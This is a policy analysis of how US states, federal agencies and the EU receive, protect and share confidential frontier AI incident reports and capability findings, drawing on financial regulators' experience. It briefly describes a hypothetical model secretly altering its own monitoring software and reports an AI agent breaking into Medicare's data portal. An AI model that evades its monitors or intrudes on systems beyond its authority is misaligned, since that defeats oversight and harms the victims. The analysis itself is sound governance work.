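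New York has chosen an office within a financial regulator to receive frontier AI reports. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT's parent department supervises banks and insurers, so the department has long experience with confidential company data. DIGIT itself is new and got its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17, and DIGIT must consider sending her office the reports it receives.

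### One incident in three states

Larch AI is a hypothetical developer that operates in all three states. On Monday, January 11, 2027, its staff discover that an unreleased model has been hiding changes to the software that monitors it. Larch's lawyers conclude this has materially increased catastrophic risk. Larch must report it to DIGIT and both Illinois recipients by Thursday, January 14, and to California by January 26, so four public bodies will have a report before any official decides to share one.

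The reports don't have to contain much. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A thief who stole Larch's report would learn that its monitoring had failed, but probably not how to make it fail again. The brevity also limits officials, who would need more from Larch to find out whether other developers' monitoring had the same flaw. DIGIT can write rules that require further information about an incident.

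Officials in any of the three states could send Larch's report to the federal government without asking Larch. California and Illinois officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, while New York officials "may consider" the same risks. None of the three laws requires later recipients to protect the report as well as the sender did, or to get permission before passing it on, as section 153(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act does for data from OFR. If California sent the report to the Commerce Department, SB 53 would not prevent Commerce from forwarding it to other agencies, although the Trade Secrets Act might restrict what its staff could disclose.

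The rules on sharing summaries of internal risk are less clear. California and Illinois expressly let officials share incident reports but have no such provision for the summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. An official could reasonably conclude that the summaries can't be shared. New York lets DIGIT share both the reports and the summaries. A federal agency might therefore learn about a dangerous capability from New York while California officials had the same summary but didn't think they could share it.

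### Public records requests

Each state exempts incident reports from its own public records law. A federal agency's copy would fall under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information but does not mention these reports by name. New York's exemption also covers reports that DIGIT sends to other government bodies, but it exempts them only from New York's law. If DIGIT sent Larch's report to an agency in Michigan, a request to that agency would fall under Michigan's records law.

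New York's exemption also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal risk made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably correct for this, since the legislature plainly meant to protect the summaries. Until one does, a requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover DIGIT's copy of a summary, and DIGIT might have to rely on a more general exception.

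The exemptions in California and New York cover incident reports submitted to the state's designated office, which leaves another gap for 24-hour warnings sent elsewhere. If Larch first warned a local police force, the force would need another ground for withholding the warning.

The public will get some information from annual reports that combine and anonymise the incidents. California's begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because few companies meet the revenue threshold, readers may be able to guess which developer had an incident, much as one of ten trading firms could work out its competitors' combined borrowing from OFR's totals.

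### Sharing between states, and with Washington

Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would not require new legislation. The phrase "other governmental entities" appears to allow this, since it isn't limited to New York. The proposal would help states without their own reporting law, and an existing platform may be safer than email. However, states would still have different records laws, and each state that joined would increase the number of people who can read the reports.

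The states have also prepared for a federal reporting system. If a federal rule is at least as strict as the state's, officials can let developers follow it instead. New York would still require developers to send DIGIT a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. California and Illinois have no such condition, so they could lose direct access to incident reports and depend on the federal government to share them. Sending reports to one federal recipient would mean fewer copies, but a state emergency agency might learn too late about an incident in its state.

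From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors must get access to everything they reasonably need, but the developer may make them read it on its premises, restrict their notes, and forbid them to copy or remove documents. This resembles the approach bank regulators adopted in July 2026, except that the developer controls the conditions. The emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive the auditors' reports with the developer's redactions, which could protect a network diagram but could also hide the worst finding from the officials who are supposed to act on it. The developer must explain each redaction as far as the security concerns allow, and must keep the full report.

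### Late notice of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

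The delay could have been harmful even if the agent did little damage. Other intruders could use the same weakness, and the portal's operators could not fix it or check what else had come through it until they knew about it. If they kept access logs for 60 days, for example, an investigator who began in September would find nothing from June.

California's SB 53 was in force at the time but probably did not require a report. Because the effects were minor, the breach would have been reportable only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government, because foreign governments are not among the bodies to which California officials may send reports. The federal government is, and it could have passed on a warning. New York's act refers to "other governmental entities", which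 might include foreign governments, but it doesn't define the phrase.

A shorter deadline would help only if the developer noticed the incident promptly. In all three states, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers or has reason to suspect an incident, so a company with weak monitoring gets more time to report. None of the laws requires the developer to tell the victim, who in this case had the most urgent use for the information. A notice to the victim could be brief. Australia needed the name of the portal and the time and method of the intrusion, but no information about OpenAI's model.

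### Voluntary testing by the federal government

Congress has not created a comparable reporting duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a possible federal bill that might draw on the state laws. The main federal tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Commerce Department's NIST, depends on developers' cooperation.

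In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave its staff access to major new models before and after release to test them and suggest improvements. CAISI may therefore learn in detail about capabilities and weak safeguards before anyone else outside the developer does. It can find problems that would never qualify as a critical safety incident, because it doesn't have to wait for harm. But a developer can decline to take part, and nobody can fine it for withholding a model.

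In November 2024 the institute also set up a taskforce to test AI's risks to national security, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce gives testers access to expertise that NIST lacks, for example on nuclear weapons. No public rule appears to list which of these agencies may see a particular company's results, or to give the company a say. General federal law provides some protection. The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information may protect the results from public requests, and federal agencies that receive them must meet the security requirements for the impact level they assign to the information.

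The White House's AI Action Plan calls for wider sharing, through an AI information-sharing centre that would link CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director and send warnings about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Wide distribution makes sense for a flaw that a model has found in power companies' software, because every company has to fix its own copy, but much less sense for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, because only the developer can repair them.

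### The confidentiality article of the EU AI Act

The EU's rules are mandatory, like the states', but they put more duties on the officials who receive information. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate these models itself, so it may collect far more information than a short incident report contains.

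Under Article 78, the Commission, national market regulators, the bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the act must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests when handling this information. Authorities may request only data "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data when they no longer need it. None of the three state laws has a deletion rule.

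The article does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The Commission and member states can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where necessary and under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Such an arrangement could have allowed the Commission to lawfully warn Australia about the Medicare breach, if the Commission had known about it.

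Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, an authority that supplies information has little control over it afterwards. Recipients must consult it before disclosing the information only in some cases involving police, border or asylum authorities, and even then it can't veto disclosure. Article 78 also doesn't exempt AI findings from the EU's general law on public access to documents, so officials who refuse a request must rely on that law's exceptions, such as those for public security and commercial interests. The article requires "adequate" cybersecurity but leaves each authority to judge its own controls. Inspectors general found the same weakness in FSOC's 2011 agreement.

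### FSOC's own work on AI

FSOC's work on AI concerns the financial system. In December 2025 the Treasury Secretary announced an AI working group to study how AI could make finance more resilient and to watch for risks AI might create. The Council's closed session in July 2026 covered the group, among other subjects. There is no public sign that the Council has received test results for a frontier model.

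The Council might still need some of these findings. If a model found a flaw in payment software that 40 national banks use, the OCC, which supervises those banks, could make sure they fix it. CAISI might learn of the flaw through testing, but it is not one of the member agencies from which section 112 lets the Council request data. DIGIT might hear of it from the developer, and could share any incident report or risk summary that mentioned it. But the flaw would not be a critical safety incident until it had caused enormous harm, and neither the state laws nor CAISI's published arrangements would require anyone to tell the OCC.

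## How the financial experience applies to frontier AI findings

If a law required someone to tell the OCC about a flaw in the banks' payment software, officials would still have to decide who else should know, and in how much detail. Financial regulators have faced that choice for 15 years. Nobody appears to have run tests comparing ways of sharing AI findings, so applying the financial regulators' experience to those findings takes inference and some invented figures.

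### The chance of a leak

Suppose n public bodies hold the same finding, and each has a probability p of losing it in a year through hacking, a deliberate leak or carelessness. If the losses are independent, the probability that all n bodies keep it safe for the year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses a p of 2 percent, compared with 1 percent in the earlier financial example, because foreign intelligence services would have strong reasons to look for AI findings. Both figures are illustrative.

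| Who holds the finding | Calculation | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bodies | 1 − 0.98³ | 6% |
| 10 bodies | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ | 18% |
| 30 bodies | 1 − 0.98³⁰ | 45% |
| 10 bodies, one of which has a 10 percent chance of losing it | 1 − (0.98⁹ × 0.9) | 25% |

If ten bodies each pass the finding to two more, 30 will have it. The official who chose the first ten might still believe that the risk was 18 percent, especially if nobody tracked the copies. In 2012, most of FSOC's federal members had no system for tracking what they exchanged.

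One weak recipient among the ten raises the risk about as much as four extra ordinary recipients would. Removing the weak recipient lowers the risk from 25 percent to 17 percent, while removing an ordinary one lowers it only to 23 percent. The uneven rules that CIGFO found suggest that some Council members were weaker recipients than others, though nobody can quantify the difference.

There is no reliable public estimate of p for any agency, but it is clearly above zero. On November 24, 2026, FinCEN announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to a limited part of its systems (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). Investigators had found no evidence of a breach of its main databases. A week later, leaders of the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the credit union regulator defended their agencies' security before a House committee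 (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*).

### Where the formula misleads

Losses are not really independent. If ten agencies keep a finding in mailboxes hosted by the same company, one stolen key might expose every copy. This may matter less for a short finding, because a thief who has one copy of an attack method gains little from nine more. It is safer for ten agencies to read the finding in one shared system and keep no copies than for each to hold its own, as long as the shared system has less than an 18 percent chance of a breach.

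A foreign intelligence service that wants a particular finding will look for the weakest agency that holds it, so that agency's p rises once outsiders know it has the finding. A shared system may also attract thieves because it holds many findings, which could cancel some or all of its advantage.

The formula's biggest fault is that it includes the risk of leaks but not the benefit of sharing. Suppose a leak would cause $1 billion of damage, and so would an attack that nobody warned about. An eleventh recipient raises the chance of a leak by about 1.6 percentage points, adding an expected cost of $16 million. If that recipient has a 5 percent chance of preventing the attack, the expected benefit is $50 million. Officials should share the finding in that case, but not with a recipient that has no power to act and no relevant expertise.

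The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect everything from banks to power plants, so it had perhaps the best claim to be told about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld this model, which later broke HAWK, from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April 2026 more than 40 companies and organisations had the model and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it, but CISA had no access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, but CISA could not examine the model directly. The NSA's British counterparts had access through the UK's AI Security Institute, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026).

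CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that it never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was absent again from the task force President Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate the government's work with AI firms and infrastructure companies. It is unclear whether earlier access to Mythos would have let CISA prevent any particular attack. The staff cuts may also have made CISA a riskier recipient, since it had fewer people to protect what it received.

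### How AI findings differ from financial data

Most financial data become less dangerous with time. Once Rowan Fund has sold its bonds, a stolen table of its positions is mainly of historical interest. A recipe for a toxin, however, may stay dangerous permanently. It may also fit on one page, so an employee could photograph or memorise it without triggering software that monitors for large downloads.

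How long agencies keep a finding therefore matters as much as how many of them have it. With p still at 2 percent a year, the chance that at least one of ten agencies loses a finding is about 3 percent if they delete it after 60 days and 87 percent if they keep it for ten years. The shorter period might suit a flaw in hospital software that hospitals can fix quickly. SIFMA recommends that regulators and firms agree in writing how long the regulator will keep a file, or set dates to review the question if they don't yet know. That advice suits AI findings even better than the bank files it was written for.

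Pooling may also bring less benefit than it does in finance. An AI finding is often complete in a single file, whereas the ten banks' contracts revealed a danger only when added together. The main reason to share an AI finding is to reach someone who can judge it or act on it. Some findings do mean more when combined. For example, if three developers report the same jump in hacking ability within a month, foreign developers may soon reach the same level, and only an official who sees all three reports would notice the pattern. But that official would need only a sentence from each developer, not the attack methods.

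Frontier AI also differs from finance in having few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. A notice that "one developer's model can break into hospital networks" could therefore refer to only about five companies, and each of the others can rule itself out. Companies that expect others to identify them may report less.

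The small number of frontier developers also has advantages. Officials could call every developer in an afternoon and station staff at all of them, which would be impractical for thousands of banks. Officials may also be useful go-betweens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers who exchange information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so a government or private intermediary may have to pass it between them.

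Finally, findings about what a model can do age quickly. Cheaper, mid-range models had become dramatically better at hacking by August 2026, according to *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026). A finding that only one unreleased model can carry out some attack may therefore be out of date within months. Keeping it secret gives defenders a short head start, which is wasted if no one tells them. OFR's negotiations with the Federal Reserve over stress-test data took several years, and a similar delay would make most capability findings worthless.

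### Arguments for telling more agencies, and fewer

Officials can't respond to a danger they don't know about. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore argues for mandatory reporting of capabilities, since a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. This is a good reason to tell the government, but telling one well-chosen agency might be enough.

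*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes a way to pass findings from that first agency to others. Developers and independent testers would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies, companies and other bodies that can reduce the harm. This would give defenders as much time as possible to prepare before the capability became public.

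In one hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then work with the developer to use the model to find flaws across several sectors so that companies can fix them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

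The scenario shows why a warning is worth sharing, but it assumes that CISA has the staff to check the result and that the companies install the fixes. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much and swamp the coordinator. They also acknowledge that giving outside researchers access to models makes it more likely that someone finds a problem, but increases the number of people who could disclose it.

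*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests that the Department of Homeland Security lead preparations for AI emergencies. The department already coordinates the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector, and an emergency that begins with AI might spread from one sector to another. Congress created FSOC for a similar reason, though the department could share warnings without collecting every technical file.

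Some evidence suggests that wider access helps defenders. British government departments found more than 400 vulnerabilities when they tested frontier models, according to *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026). In the United States, some agencies without access to Mythos asked companies to tell them about flaws as quickly as possible, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Washington Technology, 2026). One person familiar with these efforts cautioned that agencies would still have to check each flaw and decide how to respond.

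Publication is the widest form of sharing. CAISI's published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek helped businesses decide whether to use them. Officials including the National Cyber Director later told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". In his letter, he accepts that models pose security risks but argues that open findings help researchers and companies throughout the industry (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

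The argument for narrow access starts from the harm people could do with a capable model or its test results. Anthropic limited access to Mythos for this reason, and the White House opposed the company's plan to let more organisations use it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Even a limited group can be hard to secure. If each of 40 recipients independently has a 2 percent chance of a loss in a year, the chance of at least one loss is 55 percent. *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from Cal OES, California's emergency services office, mentions reports that three people gained unauthorised access to the model. Anthropic said it had revoked their access and knew of no other problems.

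Sharing findings with more recipients may also achieve little if the main delay is in fixing the flaws. Katie Moussouris, an expert on reporting software flaws, makes this argument in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, noting that only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, or about 6 percent, had been fixed. Telling another agency about a flaw doesn't help much if the software's maker has nobody free to fix it, although the agency might be able to suggest a temporary defence.

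GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* recommended a voluntary pilot in which developers would tell a single government office about their models' capabilities and use of computing power. This would limit the number of copies of the information, but the office would have to recognise when another department needed it.

Developers' promises to share findings let the developers choose who receives them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it would "aim to share" test results and plans for reducing risk with "appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious unmitigated danger to the public. It criticises this wording as vague. A developer could keep the promise by telling one agency that had no power over the systems at risk.

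The federal government adopted parts of both approaches in June 2026. President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order contains no criteria for judging what is appropriate.

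The same order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws, checks and ranks them, and helps distribute fixes to government and industry. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and other parts of government, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury Secretary, who chairs FSOC, is therefore now responsible for sharing confidential findings in software security as well as finance. However, MLex describes an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies on frontier AI.

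Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different parts of a finding. Fixes and warnings are useful only if they reach the people who run the software, which favours sharing them widely. The case for restricting access to attack methods is that they help a few specialists but could also help many criminals. On this reasoning, officials should decide separately who gets each part of a finding.

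### Five ways to share one finding

Larch AI, the invented developer from the three-state example, discovers on a Monday that its unreleased model can break into Harrow. Harrow is an invented program that staff at 600 hospitals and 40 national banks use to log in from home. Larch's test record contains four facts:

- The model can carry out the attack without human help.
- The target is Harrow.
- The attack follows a certain sequence of steps.
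- Switching off Harrow's password-reset feature blocks it for now.

Larch tells CAISI and Harrow's maker, which needs 30 days to write a permanent fix. The table compares five ways other public bodies might learn about the attack. The speeds are estimates, and the designs are simplified.

| Design | Who learns what | How fast | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pool | Ten agencies can read the whole record | Hours, or weeks if reports pile up | The attack steps, along with other unfixed flaws in the pool |
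| Review at Larch's offices | Three officials read the whole record | A day or two | Whatever the officials write down or remember |
| Summary without technical details | Every interested agency, hospital and bank learns the target and the temporary defence | About a day | A strong hint about where the flaw is |
| Approval by CAISI for onward sharing | CISA gets the whole record, and others get it if CAISI agrees | Hours for CISA, and days or weeks for the rest | The attack steps, from any approved recipient |
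| Tiers of access | Hospitals and banks get the defence, their regulators also get signs of an attack, and three bodies get the steps | About a day, if staff sort the record correctly | Mainly the less dangerous parts |

The central pool most closely resembles what FSOC and OFR were meant to do, and Gold Eagle offers early evidence of how it might work. If another developer's model had found the same flaw, the pool's staff could spot the duplicate so that Harrow's maker wouldn't have to investigate it twice. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris sees "real value" in a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected.

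However, she warns that the Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles Gold Eagle's reports has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Hospitals would meanwhile leave the password-reset feature on. She calls a store of unfixed flaws a "juicy target for adversaries", since a thief could break into one database instead of more than a thousand software projects. Other experts doubt that the Treasury has the expertise to run the clearinghouse, although large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. The pool would be safest if agencies could read Larch's record there without downloading it, because separate copies would bring back the risks in the formula.

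In July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC adopted on-site review for banks' most sensitive files, and sensitive AI findings could be reviewed the same way on the developer's premises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside frontier labs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. At Larch's offices, specialists from CAISI and CISA could watch the model repeat the attack and ask its testers whether other login programs might be vulnerable. They would learn more than from a file, and no government system would have to store the steps of the attack.

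This arrangement works well for judging how dangerous the model is, but it doesn't warn any hospitals. It also gives Larch some control over what officials see, so officials would need the right to take a copy when necessary, as bank examiners can.

A summary can warn people, as the California bulletin on Mythos did by describing the kinds of attack the model could carry out and the risks they posed. Larch's summary would have to be more specific. If it said only that a model can attack common login software, it wouldn't help thieves, but hospitals couldn't act on it either. Naming Harrow and its password-reset feature would let hospitals protect themselves that day, but would also tell attackers where to look. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to turn newly discovered flaws into working attacks within minutes.

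Officials could reduce this danger by sending the summary to all 640 users at once and telling them to switch the feature off immediately. They should expect it to leak, because if each recipient has a 2 percent chance of losing it within a year, at least one loss is nearly certain. The summary is still worth sending if most users act within hours. If the only defence were a fix that wouldn't be ready for 30 days, it might be better to wait, unless attackers were already using the flaw.

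If everyone complied, requiring CAISI's approval for onward sharing would prevent ten recipients from becoming 30 without its knowledge, which would keep the illustrative risk at 18 percent instead of 45 percent. But CAISI may not know that 40 national banks use Harrow, and CISA might hesitate to tell it if that required a long explanation. If approval took the 30 days that the OCC has proposed for some requests, Harrow's maker would have its fix ready before the banks' regulator heard about the flaw. Requiring approval also would not stop an intruder from stealing an authorised copy.

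A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. CISA could pass on Harrow's name and the temporary defence without asking, and would need CAISI's approval only to share the attack steps. If CAISI did not reply within 24 hours, a senior official outside CAISI could decide, so that the request would not be blocked or approved by default.

Tiered access applies the same idea from the start. CAISI, a technical team at CISA and Harrow's maker would hold the attack steps. The OCC and the health department would get signs that an intruder had used the flaw, so they could help banks and hospitals check their records. With three holders, the chance that at least one would lose the steps in a year would be 6 percent, compared with 18 percent with ten.

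Who should see a finding depends on its subject as well as how dangerous it is. CSET notes that a part of the Energy Department evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. The specialists there should see the details of a finding about nuclear weapons, but would have no reason to learn how to break into Harrow. If nobody decides in advance who should see what, officials may be included because of their rank. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, citing Politico, lists seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. They included two cabinet secretaries and the White House staff secretary, while CAISI's head held technical meetings the following Monday. The seven may have discussed policy without seeing technical details.

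Tiers can fail if agencies misunderstand them, as FSOC's members could misunderstand one another's labels. Larch's record would therefore need plain instructions, such as "do not copy" or "delete when the fix is ready". Formal classification has clear rules, but most hospital security staff have no clearance to read classified material, so officials would still have to write an unclassified warning for them.

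Someone must also be able to move information between tiers as circumstances change. If criminals began attacking Harrow on the tenth day, keeping the steps from hospital security teams would mostly help the criminals. If Larch found that the same method worked on software with no available defence, officials might need to restrict it further.

For this finding, combining tiers with review at Larch's offices looks best. Specialists from CAISI and CISA could study the attack steps there, while a one-page warning went to the OCC, the health department and Harrow's users by Tuesday. No agency would have to keep a copy of the steps, although officials could take one if they needed it. CISA would still need enough staff to send someone to Larch and to call the hospitals that had not switched off the feature.
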